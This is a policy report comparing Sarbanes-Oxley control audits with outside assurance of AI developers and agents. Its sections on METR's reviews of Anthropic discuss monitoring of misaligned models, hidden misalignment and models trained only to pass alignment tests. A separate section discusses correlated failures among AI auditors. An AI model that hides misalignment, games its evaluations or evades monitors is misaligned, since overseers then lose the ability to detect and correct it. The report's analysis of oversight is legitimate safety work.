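| Part | Sarbanes-Oxley | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the controls | Financial reporting | Model capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking |
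| Internal check | Management's yearly assessment | A team to monitor model safety, by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside check | Registered accounting firm | External auditor or evaluator, hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Standard | Usually COSO's framework for the company, AS 2201 for the auditor | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Board | Audit committee of independent directors | Independent committee, which companies aim to convene by 31 January 2027 |
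| Officer's regular certification | Every quarter | None |
| Inspector of auditors | PCAOB | None |
| Penalty | Civil and criminal | None |

The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, which is awkward. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The words "or evaluator" allow very different kinds of work, from a full examination of controls to a set of tests on one model. As Mascellino describes the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might learn nothing from the audit.

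The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and its text notes that legislators might eventually write the measures into law. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

State laws are binding but mostly require less outside checking. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an outside audit, so outsiders get no right of access.

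California's law has a rough equivalent of Section 302, because it forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks. The duty falls on the company, and no named officer has to sign. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to use any. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

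Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, which let each developer write its own framework, so auditors will probably have to judge each developer against the one it wrote. Such an audit can show that a developer kept its promises, but a developer that promised little will find it easier to pass.

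### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best example so far of outside assurance at an AI developer. The document under review is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as 186 pages on three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part rests on eight numbered claims, including that "Threat modeling is sufficient" and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small.

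Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

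Financial auditors sometimes approve a company's accounts but give an adverse opinion on its controls. METR's review similarly gives some reassurance about the models of July 2026 but much less about more capable successors.

The terms of the October review gave it less independence than an accountant's review has, because Anthropic could redact any part of it or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes, none of them to their conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic's conduct in this case, but readers can't tell from published reviews whether a company has blocked others.

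METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February 2026 edition adequately supported the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. No rule obliged Anthropic to act on either finding. Rosenbacke and colleagues complain about outside checks in general that, at most AI laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

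An earlier METR project is more relevant to a company that deploys agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### Embedded assessors and their right to publish

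By October the terms had improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

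OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Arrangement | What the outsider can examine | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley audit | Books, staff and controls relevant to the accounts | None over the opinion, which the company must file |
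| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction, neither of them used |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive private data | Redaction, no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever each agreed scope includes | Redaction and requests for delay |

Giving reviewers better access has not given readers better evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private material than the October review. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could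 and could not discuss.

Audit evidence is normally confidential, and nobody outside an accounting firm expects to read its working papers on the retailer's refunds. Investors still rely on the opinion because the auditor followed a published standard and a PCAOB inspector may later review the file. METR's readers have neither assurance and must trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

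### How independent are these assessors?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not and that METR would fail the independence test for accountants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It turns down cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

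The terms are now better than Gyges assumed in September, because Anthropic has since given up its veto. METR's critical findings also suggest that it can disagree with Anthropic. Gyges's objection about power has held up better. Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave, whereas a public company can't opt out of being audited. A public company can dismiss its auditor, but it must disclose the dismissal to the SEC and say whether they disagreed.

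*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* offers a less personal way to make such comparisons. It grades independence from 0 to 3 on three scales, and the lowest grade is the audit's overall grade. The table covers two of the scales.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What tampering the evidence would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company or agent reviews itself | None; it is the agent's own account |
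| 1 | A second team under the same management | Tampering by the agent, but not by whoever controls its logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Changes after the record was made, thanks to outside checkpoints |
| 3 | Someone whom another party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Records that were false when made, thanks to secure hardware |

The remaining scale gives an AI auditor a lower score the more technology it shares with the system it audits. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. That review would score 0 on this scale, while people who repeat a check themselves score 3.

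An ordinary Sarbanes-Oxley audit gets 2 for control because the client pays the auditor. METR is harder to grade because it takes no fee but has no enforceable right of access, so it falls short of 3. It is weakest on evidence, where it gets 1 if its staff read logs and documents that Anthropic controls, however many they read.

The retailer could get a higher grade with much less effort. Its lowest grade would be 2 if an accounting firm audited its refund log, an outside party kept regular checkpoints, and people or ordinary programs did the checking. The scale measures only independence, so a higher grade wouldn't make the retailer's audit more valuable than METR's. The paper warns of "well-attested irrelevance" when a badly designed audit gets a high grade.

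Shared technology will probably matter more as assessors use AI to read logs that are too long for people. The paper borrows a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent opinions that n AI auditors provide:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the auditors' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, ten auditors provide about 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more auditors never raises the total above two. The paper also estimates that if a company's internal audit team used a second agent from the same model family and relied on the provider's logs, its audit would surface 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, and none in half of the fault classes. The 5.9% follows from assumed values, including a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds, so it illustrates the paper's model and does not measure real audits.

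### Audits without agreed criteria

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI developers is premature. An auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false and a settled way to test it. Cotra argues that developers do not make standardised claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

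Anthropic's risk report supports this argument even though it is unusually well organised. It describes a certain kind of hidden misalignment as "somewhat unlikely". Two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about that, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake. Two auditors checking the payee on the same refund, however, should reach the same answer. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

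Even with agreed criteria, somebody would have to check the evaluators' work. No equivalent of the PCAOB inspects METR, Apollo Research or Accenture when they assess an AI developer. An evaluator could overlook a serious problem, or describe it more mildly to keep its access to the developer, and outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

Financial auditing also lacked these things for decades. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $20 million of stock and customer debts. Its auditors had not inspected the warehouses, because the profession did not require it. The rules changed the following year. COSO published its first framework for internal control in 1992, and Congress created a body to inspect auditors only after Enron collapsed. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older control mechanisms and found that almost every one began as a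 single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision, for example, began by agreement among banks, and legislators later made it binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar path for AI, from publication to contract to law.

This history is a good reason to begin audits before the criteria are ready, since auditors learn what to ask by doing the work, but it gives less reason to rely on the results now. Investors lost money while auditing improved, but the economy recovered and later auditors could learn from the failure. Some of the harms in Anthropic's report are catastrophic and might leave no chance to recover or learn from them. Unlike METR, early financial auditors could also work from double-entry books that companies already kept, in which every payment appears twice and the totals must agree.

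Developers could arrange part of the missing inspection without waiting for a law. They could let a second evaluator, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, read the redacted evidence in confidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. The reviewer would check METR's work roughly as a PCAOB inspector checks an accounting firm's.

The lack of criteria is a much smaller obstacle for companies like the retailer. Accountants already know how to check whether a refund went to the customer who returned the goods. An accounting firm could attest to the seven-point certification now under the profession's general attestation standards, which allow it to examine a company's statement against suitable criteria that both sides can identify. No law requires the retailer to buy such an opinion, and a firm that gave one would need staff who understand how agents fail.

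## What Sarbanes-Oxley has achieved and cost

Companies have reported on their financial controls under Section 404 since November 2004, and researchers still disagree about whether the benefits exceed the costs. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and judged the evidence on the Act's net effect inconclusive. Financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvement is weak. Stock exchanges tightened their own listing rules at about the same time, and executives had just watched Enron collapse.

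Coates and Srinivasan also suggest that public debate tends to favour the Act's critics because its direct costs are easy to count, while its benefits and indirect costs are far harder to estimate. In surveys, company officers and investors were fairly positive about the Act, though people who have paid for a system for years have some reason to defend it.

Section 404 works mainly through disclosure. A company can keep controls that its auditor considers weak as long as it discloses the weaknesses. The Act relies on investors and the threat of lawsuits to get them fixed, which can take years. Cunningham's *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), testimony to Congress by a corporate governance scholar, cites an early study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Only 59% corrected them within a year, and 30% still reported the same weakness three years later.

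### Companies on either side of $75 million

Some of the most useful evidence comes from comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold. To spare small companies, regulators let American companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outside investors hold) below $75 million delay complying with Section 404. A company with a float of $74 million is much like one with a float of $76 million, so a difference that opens up between the two groups probably comes from the rule.

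Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this threshold and a similar one at $700 million, below which foreign companies could delay only the auditor's part. Section 404 led companies to report more conservative earnings, as Congress had intended. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

These results come from the Act's early years, when companies were documenting many controls for the first time and auditors were working under a standard that the PCAOB relaxed in 2007. In a large SEC survey that Coates and Srinivasan cite, most respondents said the change cut their costs by a quarter or more. Small American companies below the size threshold had put off management's own assessment as well, so comparing them with companies above it cannot isolate the effect of the auditor's opinion.

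McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues later studied the auditor's attestation over a longer period and summarised their results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Companies that needed an attestation paid about 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones. Their selling, general and administrative expenses, which the researchers used as a stand-in for internal costs, were about 25% higher.

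The researchers found no offsetting benefit. Attested companies did not restate their accounts less often than exempt companies, and their accruals (income and expenses recorded before the cash moves) showed no fewer signs of manipulation. The weaknesses that exempt companies reported predicted later restatements at least as well as those that attested companies reported.

Control work alone is unlikely to explain the 25% figure, because administrative expenses include salaries, marketing and rent. The two groups may have differed in other ways too. Serious misstatements are rare, so a study of companies near one threshold could easily miss a modest improvement.

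The extra cost shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to its earlier level from 2011, after regulators had begun pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly. The statute's requirements for these companies had not changed, which suggests that the price of an attestation depends heavily on how closely regulators inspect the auditors.

### How often the warning came first

Control reports should warn investors before the accounts go wrong. Researchers can check this by looking up what companies that later restated their accounts (corrected figures they had already published) had said about their controls at the time.

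Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined companies that restated their accounts and were known to have had control weaknesses while those accounts were wrong. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness during that period. The rest, and their auditors, had called the controls effective. The share that reported a weakness also declined over time.

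Incentives seem to partly explain why some companies did not report weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed their management or auditor, perhaps because newcomers had less reason to protect earlier decisions. Clients of the largest accounting firms were less likely to report weaknesses, but Rice and Weber warn against reading much into that, because auditors also influence which companies restate, which may skew the sample.

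Later studies of different samples also found that most companies gave no warning. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a study of a larger sample by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, cites a 2023 study of auditors' opinions and Donelson, Ege and McInnis's 2017 study of fraud. Cunningham cites figures from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the accounting firms.

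| Study | What it examined | Share with a warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and Weber | Restating companies with known weaknesses | 32.4% |
| Rice, Weber and Wu, in American Accounting Association | 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010 | 20% |
| 2023 study, in GAO | Companies that later restated | 34% had an adverse auditor's opinion on controls |
| Center for Audit Quality, in Cunningham | Material restatements, 2013–2022 | 8–26% of control reports named the relevant issue |
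| Donelson, Ege and McInnis, in GAO | 127 fraud cases | 28% had an auditor's report of material weaknesses |

The 20% in the second row is low partly because it is calculated over all 659 companies, including those that never admitted to any weakness. Of the 659, 134 gave a warning and another 314 acknowledged weaknesses only when they restated. The 134 are 30% of these 448 companies, which is close to Rice and Weber's earlier result.

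All of these studies start from failures, so they may make the system look worse than it is. A company that reported a weakness in its refund controls, repaired it, and never had to restate would not appear in any of the samples, even though that is the outcome Congress wanted. Still, most of the companies that later had to correct their accounts had clean control reports, so a clean report gives investors little assurance.

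Auditors may miss a weakness, or find it and not report it. PCAOB inspectors concluded that accounting firms had signed an opinion on the accounts or the controls without enough evidence in 39% of the audits inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. An opinion signed without enough evidence may also still be correct.

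### Weaknesses as a sign of fraud

Donelson, Ege and McInnis found that a reported material weakness predicted the discovery of fraud within the next three years. Such reports are therefore a useful signal, even though 91 of the 127 frauds in the study occurred without a reported weakness.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 companies report a material weakness and 50 of the 10,000 turn out to be committing fraud. If 28% of the frauds follow a reported weakness, then 14 of the 1,000 companies that reported one are fraudulent (1.4%), compared with 36 of the other 9,000 (0.4%). An investor would be right to examine the first group more closely, because fraud is three and a half times as common there, but 986 of its 1,000 companies are not committing fraud.

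The study cannot show that weak controls cause fraud. Dishonest managers may neglect controls deliberately, and an auditor who has already found a weakness may search more thoroughly and so discover more fraud.

### The penalty for admitting a weakness

Companies have little reason to report a weakness unless concealing it would leave them worse off. Rice, Weber and Wu tested whether it does by following their 659 companies after the restatements. They compared the 134 that had given a warning with the 525 that had not, controlling for the size and duration of the misstatement and the share price reaction.

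| Consequence after the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had warned investors |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief | 15–26% |
| New auditor | 6–9% |

The researchers found no sign that companies were punished for failing to report. According to the American Accounting Association, they think that disclosing a weakness creates evidence against a company's managers, making it harder for the company to claim later that they knew nothing about the problem. The pattern held even among companies that appeared to have misstated their accounts on purpose.

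Companies that reported weaknesses may have had worse problems in ways the researchers could not measure, which would explain some of the difference. The sample also leaves out companies that reported a weakness and fixed it in time, and reporting may have helped them. But a manager deciding whether to report doesn't know which group the company will end up in, and having kept quiet seems safer if the accounts later prove wrong.

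### What exempt companies saved and lost

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to measure the exemption's benefits and costs in dollars. They estimated the savings by comparing audit fee growth at exempt and non-exempt companies, using data from 2003 to 2014 (freewritings.law, 2018). They then estimated what happened at exempt companies that had ineffective controls and did not disclose them.

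| Estimated effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance because companies did not fix weaknesses | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies did not disclose | $935 million |

The $719 million is the better figure to compare with the exemption's savings, and it is nearly twice as large. The $935 million reflects a delay in the fall of share prices. The shares were going to fall once the truth came out, and the delay mainly moved the loss from people who sold early to people who bought too late. That is unfair to the buyers, but it does not destroy $935 million of value. Adding the last two rows, which together come to more than four times the savings, would therefore overstate what the exemption cost.

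That estimate depends on how well the researchers inferred which companies hid a weakness, since nobody can observe this directly. Bad management may also cause both poor controls and poor profits, in which case an auditor's report would not have improved the profits.

McCallen and colleagues found no gain from attestation among companies of similar size, which seems to contradict this. Both results may be right, because all exempt companies save on fees while only the minority with hidden weaknesses bear the losses. An average across all companies near the threshold could therefore mask large losses at a few.

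### Why GAO's restatement figures do not settle it

In June 2025 GAO published an analysis of a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among companies exempt from auditor attestation, 41 of 56 (73%) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of 44 (59%) among companies whose auditors had to attest. Supporters of attestation could easily misuse this comparison.

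The 73% and 59% figures cannot show that attestation prevents errors, because every company in the sample had restated. They measure how often companies that restated blamed their controls. Testing whether attestation prevents errors would require the restatement rates for all exempt companies and all attested ones. A higher figure for exempt companies could mean that their controls are worse or that their managers are more candid about them.

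Exempt companies also tend to be smaller and younger, with less developed accounting departments, and would probably have weaker controls even if auditors examined them. The sample is also small. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance alone would produce a gap of 14 points or more in about one sample in seven. GAO says the sample does not represent companies in general.

Restatement rates across all companies tell a less dramatic story. GAO reproduces SEC figures for 2014 to 2016:

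| Type of company | Auditor must attest? | Average share issuing a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Small, excluding emerging growth companies | No | 2.5% |
| Medium, excluding emerging growth companies | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large | Yes | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth companies (recently listed) | No | 4.0% |

Small companies exempt from auditor attestation restated their financial statements about as often as medium-sized companies subject to it. Recently listed companies restated most often, but they also have the least experience with public reporting. In 2021, exempt companies made up 49% of companies and 77% of restatements, but shell companies created to buy other businesses inflated the number of restatements that year.

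According to Cunningham, the number of restatements fell from 1,788 in 2006 to 479 in 2024, but he emphasises that it has been rising again since 2020. The number of public companies fell by about two-fifths after the Act, which explains some of the drop in restatements but probably not most of it. The 2006 peak is also a poor starting point because companies were then examining their controls for the first time and finding old errors.

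### Audit fees and staff hours

Accounting firms rarely bill separately for the attestation, so GAO looked at how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption from it. GAO drew a random sample from 539 companies that lost the exemption between 2020 and 2022, and obtained fees for 98 of them. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, compared with $80,000 in the year before, when some companies were already paying auditors to prepare, and $47,000 in the year after.

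GAO also ran a regression on 96 of these companies, controlling for revenue, and found that costs were 19% higher when a company was not exempt. GAO acknowledges that the result may be biased because the sample included only companies whose exemption status had changed. Companies that outgrow an exemption are often becoming more complicated at the same time, which also raises their audit fees.

Becoming subject to attestation was more expensive in earlier years. One study that GAO cites found that fees rose by more than 50% for companies that first became subject to it between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already subject to it. The recent figure may be lower because the 2007 standard is easier and companies are better prepared, but the companies in the two samples also differ.

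Besides audit fees, companies pay for staff time to document and test each control, collect evidence and answer the auditor's questions. KPMG's 2023 survey, the most recent on hours that Cunningham cites, found an average annual budget of $1.6 million and 11,800 hours of work, roughly six people working full time. Surveys by the consultancy Protiviti found broadly similar costs. Both firms sell help with compliance, and the companies that answer such surveys may not be typical.

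Compliance costs rise much more slowly than company size. Protiviti reports that companies with a float above $10 billion spend about $2 million a year on average, while those below $1 billion spend about $1 million. A cost of $1 million is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of $5 billion. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012), in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, found that even the 2007 standard had not made the auditor's work fully proportionate to a company's size. They point out that this doesn't prove the costs exceed the benefits.

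Sources disagree on whether compliance costs are rising. GAO found little change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023, and Protiviti told GAO that internal costs had been fairly flat since 2016. But a member of one company's audit committee said the hours its auditor spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. That person blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they still applied it the same way.

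Abolishing the requirement would not save all of this money. Radical Compliance's *A Question on SOX Compliance Costs* argues that controls are now so entangled with ordinary business software that companies would have to keep most of them. Auditors also need to understand a company's controls to audit its accounts, whether or not they give a separate opinion on the controls.

### Research spending at young companies

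Another objection is that the Act discourages companies from trying new things. Abigail Allen, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, presented research on this at a June 2025 hearing (House Committee on Financial Services, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, 2025). She and two co-authors studied companies at an early stage of development, which may be large but are still exploring new products and not yet generating cash. After the Act, these companies' research spending relative to their size fell by 9% to 12%, and their patent filings fell by 6%. Their patents were also narrower, and other inventors cited them less.

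Allen suggested that compliance takes money and time away from research, and that central controls fit badly with the loose organisation that exploratory work needs. The researchers found no improvement in these companies' financial reporting to make up for the loss, though they did find one at mature companies.

John Coates of Harvard, who co-wrote the 2014 review, praised the study but interpreted it differently. He told the hearing that it showed better reporting at most companies subject to attestation, and that the costs did not outweigh the benefits even in the period Allen had examined. Both interpretations fit the results, because the disagreement is about whether to judge a general rule by its average effect or by its effect on the companies it suits least.

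Timing complicates the study because the Act took effect soon after the dot-com crash, which hit young technology companies hardest and gave them other reasons to spend less on research. Separating the effects of the Act from those of the crash requires a comparison group that the crash affected equally but the Act did not cover, and such a group is hard to find.

Frank Watanabe, who runs the drug company Arcutis, told the hearing that the company had spent about $11 million on complying with Section 404(b). That was under 1% of the roughly $1.4 billion it had spent developing its products, but Arcutis had never made a profit. It became subject to attestation in 2021 when its market value rose, became exempt two years later when the value fell, and became subject again in 2024. It had to keep its compliance systems in between because it expected to need them again.

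### The SEC's plan to exempt 1,600 companies

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to exempt most companies from the attestation requirement. The requirement currently applies to accelerated and large accelerated filers, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). In practice, those are companies with a public float of at least $700 million, or at least $75 million if their revenue is at least $100 million, with an exception for emerging growth companies.

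The proposal would keep the attestation requirement only for companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed public reports for at least five years. Management at every company would still have to assess its controls. The SEC estimates that about 1,596 companies would no longer need an attestation and about 1,146 would remain in the largest class.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins presents the plan as part of an effort to "Make IPOs Great Again" by lowering the cost of being a public company. Business groups have long called Section 404(b) one of the most burdensome rules they face, as Ho reports in *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. The SEC points out that the companies gaining relief make up only about 6% of public float, so most of investors' money would stay in companies with an attestation.

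The SEC estimates the benefits at $1.87 billion a year, but that figure covers the whole proposal, which also shortens many other disclosures. The costs it could quantify total $73,960 a year. The gap is so large only because the SEC counted changes in companies' compliance costs and put no dollar value on what investors might lose through worse information. It does discuss that risk, and says that some companies might have to pay more to raise money.

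*SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of more than $400 million in lost audit fees, which is a better guide to the cost of attestation alone. That is about $250,000 for each of 1,596 companies, close to GAO's median increase for companies that lost their exemption.

Investor groups that campaign for stricter financial regulation oppose the plan. AFREF (2026) told the SEC that the plan would harm investors and raise the cost of capital. Better Markets argues that companies stay private because private investors now offer them plenty of money, and that lighter reporting will not change this.

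Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects most strongly to the five-year rule. The rule would exempt GE Vernova, an energy company with a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, because the company separated from General Electric too recently. GE Vernova already obtains an attestation, so the rule would remove a working control. Georgiev also doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt so many companies.

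The accounting firms have money at stake, but their position is fairly moderate. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) supports simpler categories and lower costs, but says the exemptions may be too broad and the five-year period is badly tailored. It also says that technology controls are already a common source of material weaknesses, and that independent checks become more important as companies use AI in their financial reporting.

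An accountant whom Ho quotes expects the five-year rule to benefit OpenAI and Anthropic if they list their shares, since neither would need an attestation for 60 months. At present they would generally need one by their second annual report. Under the White House accord, both companies could then go a few years with an outside check on their models but none on their financial controls.

The comment period ended in July 2026. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October, so the old thresholds still applied.

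### What could carry over to AI agents

The burden on small companies would probably reappear with agents, because much of the work does not shrink with the business. To support a claim that no more than 0.5% of its refunds are wrong, a retailer needs to test about 600 and find no errors, whether it makes a million refunds a year or 20,000. At five minutes a test, that takes 50 hours, so the small retailer spends 50 times as much time per refund. The logging software and the rules also take about the same effort at any size. A payment company could reduce the burden by building one payee check for thousands of shops and paying one auditor to examine it, though each shop would still have to keep its own return records accurate.

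Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay below them. Cunningham reports that companies may buy back shares, or borrow instead of issuing new ones, to avoid reaching the size at which attestation is required. If a rule applied only above a certain number of agents, deployers would have a reason to count several agents as one. A threshold could instead use the value of the payments that agents make, which would be harder to disguise.

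Warnings come late partly because the reports are yearly. A yearly report suits accounts that close once a year, but an agent making 5,000 refunds a week could repeat an error 260,000 times before the next one. Each of the agent's refunds could be checked automatically, which would avoid that delay. However, faster detection only helps outsiders if the company tells them, and Rice and Weber's results suggest that companies don't disclose problems partly because they have reasons not to.

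The same incentive would weaken any certification for agents. If the retailer reports that 14 refunds bypassed its log, customers' lawyers can use the report to start building a case, while a competitor that has the same fault but doesn't report it appears more reliable. Reporting a failure would need to be safer for the company than hiding it. A regulator could impose a smaller penalty for failures that a company disclosed promptly, but this would encourage reporting only if someone had a realistic chance of finding undisclosed failures, for example by comparing a random sample of logs with payment companies' records.

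Accounting standards define what counts as a misstatement, and a company that finds a material one must correct it in public. Investors can therefore see which companies got their accounts wrong, and researchers can check whether those companies had reported control problems beforehand. A retailer that pays the wrong customer usually corrects the mistake privately, if at all. There is no public register of AI agents' errors, so nobody can repeat Rice and Weber's study for agents.

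Such a register would be fairly easy to define for refunds. It would be much harder to define for an agent that negotiates with suppliers or decides which complaints deserve an apology, because people would disagree about what counts as a failure.

Legislators could at least make new rules easier to evaluate than Sarbanes-Oxley has been. Coates and Srinivasan urge policymakers to design regulation so that researchers can measure its effects. The $75 million threshold made such measurement possible largely by accident. A rule for agents could apply first to a randomly chosen half of the deployers near a threshold, but all of them would have to report wrong payments in the same way from the start.

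## How long agent logs must be kept, and when they must be deleted

The customer sued the retailer eight months after the refund went astray. Many logging systems delete entries after a few weeks or months unless someone changes the setting. A company that expects a lawsuit must stop such deletion, but for most of those eight months the retailer had no reason to expect one. Whether the log survived therefore depended on retention rules that apply even when there is no dispute. The US has strict rules of this kind for auditors and brokerage firms, and the EU has one for high-risk AI systems. However, European data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

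### Seven years for auditors

The retention periods in Sarbanes-Oxley bind auditors, not the companies they audit. Section 802, now in the criminal code as 18 USC 1520, requires auditors to keep working papers for five years from the end of the fiscal period in which the audit finished, according to the text that the Department of Justice reproduces. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews*, which took effect in 2003, lengthened this to seven years from the end of the audit, to match the period that another section of the Act requires the PCAOB to set in its rules.

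The SEC's rule covers documents that an auditor creates, sends or receives in connection with an audit and that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. Auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusions as well as evidence that supports them. They can usually discard drafts and duplicates, unless these contain information that conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter.

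An accounting firm that uses an AI agent to test a client's refunds would probably have to keep the parts of the agent's log that contain analysis. If the agent wrote in its reasoning trace that hundreds of payees did not match the return records, but the final working paper listed the refunds as correct, the firm would find it hard to justify deleting the trace as a draft.

The rule does much less to preserve the client's own log. The SEC asked whether companies should have to keep documents that the auditor examines but does not take away. One company replied that it could not tell which of its databases and documents the auditor had relied on, and the SEC dropped the idea. After a large accounting firm warned that copying everything a client showed it would double its retention costs of about $4.5 million, the SEC also confirmed that auditors need not do so. If the retailer's auditor tests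 60 refunds out of a million, the auditor must keep its notes on those 60 for seven years, but the rule lets the retailer delete its own log entries for all one million.

### Write-once storage or an audit trail

Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account, have much stricter duties. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records they must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long they must keep them. They must keep the daily record of trades for six years and business communications for three. Investment advisers must keep communications for five years, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*.

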